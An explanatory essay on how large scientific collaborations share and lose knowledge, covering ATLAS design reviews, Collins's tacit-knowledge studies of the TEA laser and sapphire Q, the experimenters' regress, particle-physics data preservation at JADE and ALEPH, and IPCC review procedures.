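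In *Generating Knowledge in a Connected World*, Boisot hypothesizes that the whole ATLAS detector is a boundary object. He compares it to a roundabout, where drivers coordinate by watching the same junction instead of obeying traffic lights. It is hard to see what evidence would count against this hypothesis, because people who build anything together share the object they are building.

A shared object can also hide a disagreement. When ATLAS was choosing its calorimeter, two groups with rival designs presented simulations of how well their designs would work. The results looked comparable, but the groups had built different assumptions into their programs, so the panel reviewing the designs couldn't tell which was better. It delayed its recommendation until the groups had results from prototypes. If the panel had compared only the final numbers, it might have chosen a detector because of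 the assumptions in one group's simulation.

### How ATLAS chose its detector

ATLAS began in 1992 as a merger of two groups, EAGLE and ASCOT, which had started on competing designs. Much of the technology didn't exist yet, and the institutes had signed only an unenforceable agreement. If the leaders had imposed a design, institutes that preferred another could have left and taken their money and expertise with them.

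Tuertscher and colleagues studied how the collaboration made these choices. They read minutes, reports and private notes, had an archive of 128,015 emails, conducted 108 interviews, and made 12 visits of about a week each. They relied mainly on documents from the time, because people who know how a decision turned out may misremember how they reached it.

ATLAS set up a review panel for each major part of the detector. Each panel included supporters of the competing designs, neutral members who worked on other parts, and sometimes outsiders. Each side studied the other's design and sent what one physicist called "nasty questions" in writing. The other side had to answer them at the next meeting. The papers were open to the whole collaboration, so people who weren't on a panel could also object. Some panels took one or two years. The institutes then voted, with one vote each and a two-thirds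 majority required, but by then most people usually agreed.

Physicists had to learn how a rival's design worked to find its weak points. They also learned about neighbouring parts of the detector, because a choice in one part could cause problems in another. Tuertscher and colleagues call the result interlaced knowledge, meaning pockets of shared knowledge within and between groups. Many people knew enough about some other group's work to challenge it. In Wagenknecht's terms, this made some of their dependence on each other less opaque.

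Input from other specialists helped when engineers wanted to cool the ATLAS inner detector with binary ice, a slurry of ice and liquid. The engineers had concentrated on how well it removed heat. Physicists working on other parts of the detector pointed out the danger to their equipment, including from leaks, and ATLAS chose a different cooling system.

### A smaller magnet and a noisy cable

Interlaced knowledge didn't prevent every mismatch. In late 1994 the groups agreed on provisional boundaries between their parts of the detector so they could work separately. Then the planned magnet, with 12 coils and an opening 10 metres wide, proved too expensive and risky. A working group that included magnet experts and people from other parts of the detector recommended eight coils and an opening of 9.4 metres.

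The smaller magnet left only 90% of the original space for everything inside it, and the inner detector's electronics no longer fitted. A task force made room by opening gaps between the calorimeter and the muon detectors for extra cables and cooling pipes. But magnetic fields from nearby power supplies produced noise in the new cables. The task force solved that problem with shielding, but the shielding put more material in the particles' path, which could disturb the calorimeter's measurements.

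Each change solved one group's problem and created another for its neighbours. The groups had agreed on the available space, but that agreement didn't cover magnetic fields or how particles would behave in the shielding. A trading zone works best when people know in advance what they need to exchange. The ATLAS groups often found out what they needed to exchange only when something went wrong, so they had to keep talking after dividing up the work.

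### The muon revolt

One panel, for the muon detectors, did its job badly in 1993. It listened to presentations of the competing designs but asked few questions, and it referred people who raised old questions to the minutes. ATLAS's spokesperson warned that the rest of the collaboration couldn't follow what the panel was doing. When the panel recommended a design with little explanation, supporters of the losing designs revolted.

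They had a good case. The chosen design was slightly better on paper, but the panel had ignored problems with manufacturing and installing it precisely enough. Scientists working on the rival designs had already tried to solve these problems in their own proposals. ATLAS rejected the recommendation, and the panel started again with extra workshops and much tougher questioning.

Tuertscher and colleagues used this episode to test whether arguing over designs spreads knowledge. They used a computer to search 2,419 technical documents for words associated with giving reasons, such as "because" and "therefore". They also mapped which areas of expertise each group's authors connected. The calorimeter group gave more reasons early on and had more connected knowledge, and the muon group largely caught up after the revolt.

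| | Calorimeter | Muon detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Design tasks delayed by unexpected technical problems | 9% | 14% |
| Average delay of design tasks | 2.7 months | 6.7 months |

These differences fit the idea that early argument prevents later trouble, but Tuertscher and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't establish the cause. There were only two groups, and the muon detectors may have been harder to build. The computer analysis also depends on how people write, which is only a rough guide to how well they argue. The timing is also a problem, because the data on delays come from a database that began in 1997, when the muon group was already giving about as many reasons as the calorimeter group. So the explanation works only if the damage from those early meetings lasted for years. That is possible, because a poor early choice can constrain everything that engineers build around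 it, but ATLAS had thrown out the panel's first recommendation.

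## What can an experimenter not put in writing?

ATLAS's groups often discovered what they needed to tell each other only after something had gone wrong. One reason is that experimenters know more than they write down. The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put, or cannot put, into words. If a published method leaves some of it out, a reader can follow every instruction and still fail. Harry Collins studied this by watching physicists try to copy other people's equipment, once with a laser and once with a sapphire crystal.

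### A laser that nobody built from the papers

Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Physicists wanted higher pressures for a more powerful beam, but nobody else had got much past half an atmosphere. At high pressure, electricity tends to jump through the gas in an arc, like lightning, instead of energising all of it evenly. The Canadians sent the current across the laser instead of along it, in pulses too short for an arc to form. The device fitted easily into a laboratory and cost between £500 and £2,000. Someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

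Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, reports that by the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories, five in universities and two run by the government, had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven and at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass on the technique. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that got a laser working had learned from one that already had one, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. One group outside the study built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not find out why it failed, and gave up.

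Secrecy was partly to blame. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a paper always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough for others to do it. University scientists who feared competition answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors who didn't know what to ask learned little. The most helpful British laboratory was a government one, so far ahead that it had no reason to worry about rivals.

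But complete openness would not have solved the problem, because the people with working lasers did not fully understand them. One had four theories of how they worked, all contradicting each other. The laboratory that had developed one design supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. A British laboratory found this impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, another had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

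Another unstated detail was the length of one wire. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explains that a circuit diagram shows a capacitor connected to the laser's top electrode but not how far apart they should be. The capacitor is big and heavy, so anyone working from the diagram would naturally put it on the bench and run a long wire up to the electrode. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. A TEA laser depends on a very rapid pulse, and a longer wire has more inductance, so it resists rapid changes in current more strongly.

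Collins later followed a physicist called Harrison, who built two TEA lasers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Harrison had experience with such lasers and excellent contacts among the experts, but he still had great difficulty. Both lasers worked once he had done a good deal of his own detective work and found the errors in his apparatus. So contact with experts did not guarantee success either.

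Physicists twice told Collins about failed attempts to learn to build the laser from someone who had all the details but had never built it. So Collins would probably have taught laser building poorly, however fluently he came to talk about physics.

Collins chose the TEA laser partly because tacit knowledge would be easy to see in a new field with visible apparatus, so we can't tell from his study how much it matters elsewhere. Papers can also be made more detailed, and a later article on the laser included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. But when an American laboratory decided to follow it, its physicists first phoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. After the call they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

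### Twenty years of failing to make sapphire ring

The quality factor, or Q, of a material measures how long an object made of it goes on vibrating after someone sets it ringing. Q is proportional to both the frequency of the vibration and the time it takes to fade:

Q = π × frequency × time for the vibration to shrink to 37% of its original size

The builders of gravitational-wave detectors needed mirrors with a high Q. The heat in a mirror makes it vibrate slightly all the time, and a high Q confines most of that motion to a narrow band around the mirror's natural frequencies. This leaves less noise at the frequencies where physicists look for gravitational waves.

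For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Physicists at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement, and until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million, as Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, recounts. The crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so by the formula the Russians' best ones would have rung for some 53 minutes and the best Western ones for less than seven. (Collins mentions ringing times of tens of years, which must be a slip, since he also reports that 20 minutes was long enough for a good measurement.)

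Western physicists had reasons both to believe the Russians and to doubt them. A high Q for sapphire broke no known law of physics. A falsely low value is also much easier to get than a falsely high one, because a crystal can lose energy in many ways but hardly anything will accidentally keep it ringing. But the Russians might have been using special crystals developed for the military, and the Cold War had left few personal ties between the two sides. Braginsky was well known among gravitational-wave physicists, though the eminent American experimenter Robert Dicke had publicly disputed one of his team's earlier results in another field.

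In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. The physicists did not measure a high Q in either place. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it, but never measured a Q above 20 million. When they emailed him, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had told them.

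This sounds like an excuse, and Collins remarks that a similar story about a paranormal effect would almost count as disproof. The Glasgow group still believed Checkhov. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after 90 hours of work in a week, they measured a Q of over 100 million. They got a similar value from sapphire grown in America, so the Russian crystals did not explain the result. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford without any Russians present.

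### Silk thread and pork fat

To measure Q, the physicists hung a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread, clamped its ends above the cylinder, and pumped the air out of the chamber. They set the crystal ringing with an electric field, switched off the field, and used a laser to watch the vibration fade. Any energy that escaped into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air made the Q look lower than it was.

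Checkhov did many things differently from his hosts. He used fine Chinese silk instead of steel piano wire. He kept the thread very short, which made it less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. For trial runs he accepted a poorer vacuum, which halved the two-and-a-half-hour pumping time and let him try more arrangements. He also kept making tiny adjustments for days before accepting a value, whereas the Glasgow physicists would in the past have been tempted to stop when several runs in a morning gave the same Q.

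The thread also needed grease so that it would not rub against the crystal. Too much grease made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. Checkhov sometimes used pork fat and sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. When the Glasgow physicists copied him, they found that only some people had the right kind of skin, and their laboratory notebook recorded whose grease was on each thread.

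Collins lists five kinds of tacit knowledge that people can pass on by working together.

| Kind | Why a paper doesn't pass it on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The experimenter wants to keep it secret, or the journal has no room for it | Using a poorer vacuum for trial runs |
| Mismatched salience | The writer doesn't realise what readers need to know, and readers don't know what to ask | Keeping the thread very short |
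| Ostensive | Someone has to point to it, demonstrate it or let others feel it | How much grease is enough |
| Unrecognised | The experimenter does it without realising that it matters | Some of the habits involved in preparing the thread |
| Uncognised or uncognisable | People can do it without knowing how they do it | Speaking one's native language grammatically |

Collins assigned some of the details to two or three kinds at once. He thought none of the knowledge Glasgow got from Moscow was uncognisable, because both groups already shared the general language of physics. He also expected that scientists would often come to recognise unrecognised knowledge as they understood a technique better, and could then write it down.

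Most of what the Glasgow group lacked was therefore unwritten but could have been written down. Some of it was already in print. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues recommended a fatty film where the thread touches the crystal, and gave pork fat as an example. It also had a diagram of a crystal hanging from a very short thread, but a reader could easily have assumed the thread was not drawn to scale. The book did not make clear how much depended on these details, which became apparent during a week beside Checkhov.

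### When nobody knows the right answer

Nobody had to argue about whether a TEA laser worked, because its beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. In 1972 Collins visited laboratories around North America, including some that were trying to detect gravitational waves. Towards the end of the trip he realised that he couldn't study how people learned to build a working detector, because the physicists disagreed about which detectors worked.

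Physicists looking for gravitational waves faced a problem that the sociologist Harry Collins called the experimenters' regress. To find out whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, they needed a good detector, one that would register waves if they were there and nothing if they weren't. But the physicists didn't yet know whether the waves were there, so they couldn't tell whether a detector was giving the right answer.

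Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland had built the first gravitational-wave detectors in the 1960s, using heavy aluminium bars that should ring faintly when a wave passed. He looked for moments when two distant bars rang together, since a slammed door or a passing lorry would disturb only one. According to a Physics Today article at the time, he had been reporting signals since 1967, and other experimenters had tried without success to reproduce them in "similar, but not identical" experiments. Tyson, in *Detection of Gravitational Radiation*, counted five independent groups that had looked for simultaneous signals. Only Weber claimed to have found more than chance would produce, so either his detectors were registering something other than gravitational waves or the other groups' detectors were missing them.

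If everyone had accepted the other experiments as proper copies of Weber's, their failure would have counted heavily against him. But Collins's work on the laser had shown that an apparent copy can fail because of a detail nobody noticed. Collins argued that experimental method alone could not settle which experiments were competent, and that the physicists settled it by negotiation, which also depended on their careers, their other commitments and what they thought would be useful for future work. Perovic (2017) summarises the argument in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, writing that the agreement that breaks the circle comes essentially from outside the experiment.

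### Franklin's reply

Allan Franklin, who writes on the philosophy of experiment, thinks that physicists broke the circle by ordinary good reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which he co-wrote, gives his side of the dispute. By his count, six experiments had failed to find Weber's signals. Physicists can calibrate a detector without knowing whether gravitational waves exist, by giving it a pulse of known energy from another source. When Weber's critics did this, their detectors registered the pulses. Neither Weber nor his critics could find such pulses using his preferred method of analysis.

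Weber replied that real gravitational waves might last longer than the test pulses, and that his method was better at finding long ones. So the critics analysed their own data with his method and also searched specifically for long pulses, but found nothing. They had also exchanged data and computer programs and confirmed each other's results.

Weber's work also had more basic problems. He admitted that a programming error had produced false coincidences between his detectors. He had also reported coincidences between two sets of data that were in fact recorded four hours apart, so no single wave could have caused them. In late 1974, one critic wrote in Physics Today's *Detection of gravity waves challenged* that Weber's group had published "no credible evidence at all" for its claim.

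Collins published a response to Franklin in 1994. His case rests on the fact that a calibration pulse is only a substitute for a gravitational wave, so using one assumes that the detector would respond to both in much the same way. In a summary of his work on a Cardiff University site, he writes that Weber could have held out for longer by refusing to accept calibration with electrical pulses. Other groups had tested detectors with the gravity of rotating weights, but Weber could have objected that the pull of a nearby weight isn't a wave either. In 1984 Weber proposed a theory that seems to imply this objection.

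The two men also disagree about how the dispute ended. According to *Relativistic Lighthouses* (2014), Franklin thought the few who still supported Weber were behaving irrationally and had put themselves outside scientific discussion. Collins thinks physicists can always keep a debate open, and that the community holds together because its core members can eventually agree without the holdouts.

Collins is right that no rule forced Weber to give up. But each way of holding out would have required him to assume something else about gravitational waves without separate evidence, and it is reasonable to believe a claim less as it needs more such assumptions. The programming error and the four-hour gap are also harder for Collins to explain as negotiation, because anyone could recognise them as mistakes without first deciding whether gravitational waves existed. These mistakes removed much of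 the reason for thinking that Weber had found gravitational waves, though they didn't prove that there were none to find.

Franklin accepts that Weber's case is unusual. He argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that in most physics experiments the substitute is clearly good enough, and that where there is doubt, physicists put considerable effort into checking it. CMS, for example, checked its use of electrons to calibrate photon energies. Weber was using a new kind of instrument to look for something nobody had ever detected, which is the situation where the regress is most troublesome.

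Precision measurements have a milder version of this problem. Physicists have measured the gravitational constant, which sets the strength of gravity, for more than two centuries, and some of the best modern values still differ by several times their stated uncertainties. At least some of the teams must have missed an error, but a team can't check its apparatus against a known value, because nobody knows the value well enough. It can check its masses, lengths and timings separately, or let a different team run the same apparatus in another laboratory. If the result changes, something the original team never wrote down probably affects it, and if it stays the same, the fault may be in the apparatus or in another team's experiment.

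### What a visit transfers

The Glasgow physicists believed the Russian measurement before they had seen a high Q anywhere. Their leader told Collins that if you work with someone for a week, "you either trust them or you don't". Trust alone would be a poor reason, since Victor Ninov's colleagues at Berkeley presumably trusted him too, but the leader also had better evidence. The measurement improved when they made a change Checkhov suggested, and got worse when they made one he had warned against. A physicist who keeps making correct predictions about an apparatus probably understands it, and nobody could have learned from Checkhov's papers that he did.

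Trust also affected how long the group persevered. One physicist told Collins that a helium-neon laser takes so much patience to line up that anyone who didn't already know it could work would never believe it. Researchers who expect a measurement to take a week may reasonably conclude after a month that the original claim was false. Collins therefore suggests that papers report how many attempts the first success took and how many a typical measurement takes now. This would add a few lines to a paper, though he concedes that it would look like weakness under present conventions.

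Members of a collaboration have an advantage here because they can work in each other's laboratories and share shifts on the same detector. An analyst who reads a colleague's internal note learns only what the colleague thought to write down, and may learn more from a week with the calibration group. These exchanges have to happen while the experts are available, since their skills may disappear when an experiment closes. Collins told Physics Today that video meetings work reasonably well between people who already know each other, but that scientists develop trust in small groups that meet in person. Early answers to his survey of scientists during the pandemic seemed to support him, though he acknowledged that the numbers were small.

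A group that learns a technique by visiting the original team may copy its mistakes as well as its skills. If Checkhov's method had inflated the Q, the Glasgow physicists would probably have inflated it too. In July 1999, an Australian group briefly reported what Collins describes as an independent replication of the Russian results, using tungsten wire. The report suggests that a visit to Moscow was not strictly necessary, and it is better evidence that the Russians were right than another success by people Checkhov had taught.

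## What is lost when an experiment ends?

CERN shut down LEP in 2000, but CMS still calibrates its photon measurements with the Z mass that LEP's experiments measured. Physicists often use a result for decades after the machine that produced it is gone. To check such a result, or learn something new from the same collisions, they need much more than the recorded data.

Suppose a physicist wants the cross section of some process, a measure of how readily it happens when particles collide. She calculates

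cross section = (N − B) / (ε × L)

Here N is the number of events she selected, B is how many of them are probably background, and ε is the fraction of genuine events that the detector records and she selects. L is the integrated luminosity, which measures how many chances particles had to collide in the accelerator.

To find N, she needs the data, software to read them, a computer that can run it, and the calibrations that turn signals into energies. B and ε usually come from simulated collisions, so she needs either stored samples or a working simulation of the detector. L comes from separate records. She also needs documentation of what each number means and, ideally, people who remember the exceptions, such as a month when part of the detector was off. *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics* (Basaglia, Bellis and colleagues, 2023) counts all of this as data, including the "diffuse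 knowledge" in minutes, logbooks and address books.

### Tapes in aluminium boxes

JADE was an experiment at DESY, the particle physics laboratory in Hamburg. From 1979 to 1986, it recorded collisions between electrons and their antiparticles at energies from 12 to 46.8 GeV. About 130 people worked on it over its lifetime. In *The JADE Experiment at the PETRA e+e- collider*, Bethke and Wagner (2022) recall that the collaboration had no plan for keeping its data after the last analyses came out in 1990 and 1991.

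DESY's computer centre deleted archived tapes that nobody had used for a while, unless their owners answered its warnings or had declared the files "holy". By 1990 most of the JADE experiment's simulated collisions were gone. The real data, about a terabyte on thousands of tapes, went into 23 aluminium boxes that only a forklift could move. The centre removed the tapes from its catalogue. A few years later DESY wanted the space back, and in 1996 it decided to retire the mainframe that could read the tapes.

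A few former members saved what data they could. They gave up the raw data and, by the summer of 1997, had copied the reconstructed events to 600 cartridges, which at 800 MB each could hold less than half a terabyte.

Copying was difficult because JADE's programmers had saved memory by packing numbers of different lengths, and sometimes single bits, into the same record. Computers also store the bytes of a number in different orders, so a machine that used the opposite order from the old mainframe would read a two-byte 1 as 256. To convert the records, the rescuers needed the source code of the program that had organised them. The code was officially protected, but DESY no longer had it. They eventually found a copy, but it no longer compiled on the mainframe.

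The luminosity files, which supply L in the formula, had also disappeared. Members searched worldwide without success until Jan Olsson, a JADE physicist at DESY, found a printout. It was on green recycled paper and too faint to scan, so the numbers had to be typed into a computer. A checksum routine in the old software detected five typing errors. Without the printout, physicists could still have studied the shapes of JADE's events but could not have calculated cross sections.

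Olsson and Pedro Movilla Fernandez, a student at Aachen, had the main software running again by 1999. They rewrote code that was in obsolete dialects of Fortran and checked the new version by comparing its simulated events with old ones. Nobody found the program that simulated the muon detector. The revived software ran only on one family of IBM machines until a small group in Munich, led by Andrii Verbytskyi, began moving it to Linux in 2015.

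### New results from the old collisions

The rescuers wanted to measure the strong coupling, which sets the strength of the force between quarks. Theory predicts that it falls as the collision energy rises, and more steeply at JADE's energies than at LEP's. Bethke (2010), in *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics*, gives the value from JADE's era as 0.14 ± 0.02 at 35 GeV. Most of that uncertainty came from the theory of the time, including the models of how quarks turn into the particles a detector records.

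The models used to simulate collisions had improved by the late 1990s. Physicists simulated new collisions with modern programs, using settings that LEP's teams had chosen to fit data at 91 GeV, and passed them through the revived simulation of JADE's detector. The simulated events matched the real ones even at 14 GeV, where the old models had worked so badly that JADE had hardly used its data from that energy.

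The best new value of the coupling, converted to the energy of the Z mass, is 0.1172. Its total uncertainty is about 0.005, with contributions of 0.0006 from statistics, 0.0020 from the experiment, 0.0035 from the models of particle formation and 0.0030 from the rest of the theory. The relative uncertainty fell from about 14% to 4%, although the two values refer to different energies. JADE's data alone now rule out a constant coupling with 99% confidence.

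The *Status Report of the DPHEP Study Group* (2012) warns that rescuing JADE's data took "huge individual commitment" and some luck. JADE is famous because the rescue worked, so it is weak evidence of how often such rescues succeed. Arbey, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics*, say that the heritage of complex particle physics experiments is "in general lost". They estimate, from a rough comparison with CERN's own list of experiments, that only a few per cent of experiments are working on preservation.

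### What it took to reuse ALEPH's data

ALEPH, one of LEP's four experiments, archived its data. *Data Preservation at LEP* (2009) describes a policy that lets outsiders publish from the data if at least one author is a former ALEPH member. According to *Opportunities for theory studies with public collider data* (2022), these projects relied on ALEPH physicists who worked closely with the outsiders, partly as volunteers. CMS, by contrast, publishes data with documentation for outsiders to use.

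One group used ALEPH's archived data to study whether particles from the same collision tend to fly off in related directions. In events with more than 50 particles, the directions were more strongly related than the simulation predicted. *Two-particle azimuthal correlations in e+e- collisions at 91-209 GeV* (2022) explains that the only simulated samples available were those ALEPH had archived, which all came from one program. This makes it harder to tell whether the program lacks some real physics or describes the detector slightly wrongly.

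The ALEPH collaboration last validated its software on a version of Linux that lost support in November 2020. Fanini, Ganis and Maggi (*LEP Data@EDM4hep*, 2026) recreated that system on a modern computer, used a Fortran program to print the contents of ALEPH's files as text, and converted the text into a current format.

Researchers tested a conversion of the ALEPH experiment's data to another format by applying the same selections to 367,501 events in both formats. Only ten events passed a selection in one format and failed it in the other. In one of them, a particle had a momentum of 3.005 GeV according to ALEPH's software and 2.994 GeV in the converted file, and the selection required more than 3 GeV. ALEPH's software applied small corrections as it read the data, and those corrections were not stored in the files.

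Ten events hardly matter here, and Fanini and colleagues see an advantage in having data closer to the original. But that momentum differs by nearly 0.4%, while CMS measured the Higgs mass to about 0.1%. Someone who used the converted momenta for a precise measurement without knowing about the corrections could get a badly wrong answer.

The converted data are already useful. *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics* (Bellis, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning program that identifies sprays of particles from bottom quarks. When it finds the same share of these sprays as ALEPH's old method, it lets through as little as a tenth as much background.

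### Four levels of preservation

The Data Preservation in High Energy Physics (DPHEP) study group formed at the end of 2008, as several large colliders were closing. It defined four levels of preservation (*The DPHEP Study Group*, 2013). Benefits, complexity and costs all rise with the level.

| Level | What physicists keep | What it permits | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extra documentation, such as tables behind a paper's graphs | Looking up details of published results | The least work |
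| 2 | Data in a simplified form, such as each particle's energy and direction | Teaching, outreach and simple analyses | Converting the data and explaining the format |
| 3 | The analysis software and the data in the format it reads | Full new analyses that accept the original reconstruction | Keeping the analysis software usable |
| 4 | The basic data, with the reconstruction and simulation software | Reconstructing events again and simulating new processes | Substantial work to prepare and maintain, with experts for the calibrations |

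The new measurements of the strong coupling needed most of level 4, because physicists had to run modern simulated collisions through a simulation of JADE's detector. MINERvA, a neutrino experiment that ran at Fermilab until 2019, stopped short of that level. It has released its data, existing simulated events and analysis software, but moving the full simulation to current computers would take more effort than the collaboration can provide. Users can imitate a new theory by giving some simulated events more weight and others less, but they cannot add a kind of event that the original program never produced.

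Even level 4 preservation requires people. The study group's interim report, *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics* (2009), advises against redoing official calibrations or retuning the simulation without high-level experts.

Basaglia and colleagues estimate that dedicated preservation projects produced about 10% of the experiments' papers for a few thousandths of the total cost. That is an excellent return, but the estimate may understate the cost because volunteers do most of the long-term work.

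Physicists can keep old software usable by freezing it inside an imitation of its original computer, as with ALEPH, or by continuing to adapt it. H1, an experiment that ran at DESY until 2007, chose to adapt its software and still maintains level 4. Its physicists have moved the software to several new systems since 2012 and can still simulate the whole detector. Freezing avoids introducing new errors, but the frozen programs become harder to run and less secure. Adapting requires people who can tell whether the new version gives the right answers.

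### Preservation at CERN in 2026

CERN's policy calls for its experiments to release substantial datasets within five years of collecting them. CMS has released data from the collider's first run, and LHCb, another experiment there, has announced the release of its own. ATLAS released its first open data for research in July 2024, followed by heavy-ion collision data and more than 12 billion simulated events. JADE's data became available on the same public portal in 2026.

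Releasing data doesn't ensure that physicists can still do everything with them. ATLAS promises to keep all its raw data, but Bellis and colleagues report that it no longer actively supports processing the data from its first run, in which it discovered the Higgs boson. It will drop support for the next two runs once the upgraded collider starts, because recalibrating them would take too much work. Physicists will then be able to use those runs only in the simplified format that ATLAS also releases to the public, though they can still simulate new events.

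The older data can also be corrupted or lost. All of CERN's copies of the LEP data are in one building. The DELPHI collaboration found that some of its files were corrupt and that it had lost the original recording of the first pair of W bosons seen at an electron-positron collider. Luckily, another file contained a copy. Czech physicists are now setting up a second archive for DELPHI's data.

CERN has tools, such as REANA and RECAST, for storing an analysis so that other people can run it again, but the ATLAS collaboration says few of its analysts use them. Several groups have recently rebuilt analyses from open data using AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. ATLAS hopes this use of agents will reduce the work of preserving analyses.

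### "Ask your colleague"

Feger, Dallmeier-Tiessen and colleagues (2019), in *Designing for Reproducibility*, interviewed twelve physicists, from doctoral students to working-group conveners, about documenting and sharing their work. Eight were from CMS, three from LHCb and one from ATLAS. The interviewers also showed them a prototype of CERN Analysis Preservation, a service where physicists describe an analysis on a web form and store its data and code.

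Documenting an analysis takes time and brings the analyst little reward. One convener said that a few extra citations were only a mild incentive and that starting a new analysis was more attractive. He expected perhaps 5% of physicists to document their work after finishing it. The other convener thought that people would fill in compulsory forms carelessly.

Physicists usually find things out by asking each other. One summed up the practice as "ask your colleague", and another described going through a chain of friends to find somebody who had worked on a project in 2009. Sometimes the only record of a decision was a slide from a meeting two years earlier. Asking around works badly for shy people and newcomers, and it stops working once the person with the answer has left.

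The interviewees were more willing to document their work if doing so would help them straight away. They wanted a service that could run their analyses, warn them when an input was out of date, and stop other people from deleting files they needed. One wanted to compare his list of simulated backgrounds with other analysts' lists, because leaving out a single background can make ordinary events look like a new particle.

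These are plausible incentives, but most of the physicists had only just seen the service they were discussing. The low use of REANA and RECAST at ATLAS suggests that being able to rerun an analysis is not enough of an incentive by itself, although only one of the twelve physicists worked at ATLAS.

### What a program can't explain

*Preservation through modernisation* (2021) argues that H1's programs are important documentation of its data. This is partly true. Anyone who reads ALEPH's code, for example, can find the momentum corrections and reproduce them exactly, but the code may not explain why somebody chose them or whether they are valid for a kind of event that nobody was studying at the time.

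Graham Wilson of the University of Kansas recently returned to data from OPAL, another LEP experiment. He ran the old software on a laptop and quickly reproduced results from 2000. He then compared real electrons with simulated ones and found that the real ones left energy in about 3% fewer calorimeter blocks. He suspects that the simulation contains too much material in front of the calorimeter. Rerunning the original analysis would have repeated this fault every time, and Wilson noticed it only because he had a new question.

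Preserved software lets people repeat a calculation and gives them a chance to rebuild some of the understanding behind it. Wilson has already made one part of the OPAL analysis ten times better at rejecting cosmic rays. As a student, Movilla Fernandez learned how JADE's programs worked by repairing them. But he had Olsson to work with. In 2010, more than a decade after the software was running again, Bethke wrote that analysing JADE's data still required experts. Someone who starts after the last expert has died will have to guess which oddities are mistakes and which are deliberate.

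### Who answers for an old result?

An experiment could satisfy the rule of accountability when it publishes and break it thirty years later without anyone doing anything wrong. In 2022, Bethke and Wagner published a group photograph from JADE's 2009 reunion. Six of the people in it had died by then, and the caption lists another only as an "unidentified person".

The rule can fail even while an experiment is running. One convener whom Feger and colleagues interviewed spoke of "orphan analyses", which nobody is responsible for any more. He expected them to become more common, because analyses are taking longer while contracts stay the same length.

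ALEPH tries to keep somebody accountable by requiring a former member among a paper's authors. However, any former member qualifies, so a muon specialist could meet the requirement for a paper that depends on the calorimeter. The requirement will also become impossible to meet once the last member has died. MINERvA only suggests that outsiders recruit a current or former member as a co-author, and its spokespersons find someone to deal with questions. This should work well while those people are still in touch. At BABAR, a California experiment that stopped taking data in 2008, older members are retiring or can't be reached, and younger ones have moved on.

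If the rule applied only at publication, old results would pass, but today's users would have nobody to ask when a problem appeared. They would have to rely on the original reviews and on agreement with other measurements. This is quite good evidence for the Z mass, since four experiments measured it. CMS's photon calibration adds nothing to that evidence, because it assumes the Z mass is right.

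CDF's disputed measurement of the W mass is harder to check now that the Tevatron has closed. Basaglia and colleagues reported in 2023 that CDF's data were stored at Fermilab and in Italy, but that there was no intention to maintain the facility for analysing them. If CDF did make a mistake, the people most likely to find it are those who ran the detector until 2011, and they will need working software to look for it.

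## How does the IPCC reach conclusions beyond any author's expertise?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, does no original research, as *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) points out. Its authors read other people's papers and judge what those papers jointly support. The sixth assessment, which ended in 2023, cited about 60,000 works, according to the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a workshop briefing that the Panel has not endorsed.

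Working Group I, which covers the physical science, published its part in 2021. Of its 234 authors, 198 wrote the chapters and 36 were review editors. They cited about 14,000 works and received 78,007 comments from experts and governments. That is an average of about 70 works and nearly 400 comments per writer, which one person could manage. But someone who read one of the 14,000 works every day would need 38 years to finish and would still lack the training to judge most of them.

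### From outline to summary

A report takes three or four years, and the main steps are these:

1. Scientists meet to draft an outline, and the Panel, which consists of 195 governments, agrees it.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, usually five or six for each place. Scientists whom the Panel has elected to lead the working group choose among them.
3. Teams of 10 to 20 people write the chapters. Coordinating lead authors take responsibility for a whole chapter, lead authors write sections of it, and contributing authors supply technical material.
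4. Outside experts comment on a first draft. Experts and governments then comment on a second, along with a draft summary for policymakers.
5. Governments comment on the summary once more, then meet to approve it line by line. They accept the full report as a whole, without negotiating its text.

The authors must answer every outside comment, either accepting it or giving a reason not to. Two or three review editors per chapter check that they have. The IPCC later publishes all the comments and answers, whereas ATLAS and CMS keep their internal reviews private. The work is tedious, and *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023) found that outdated tools for handling comments made it worse.

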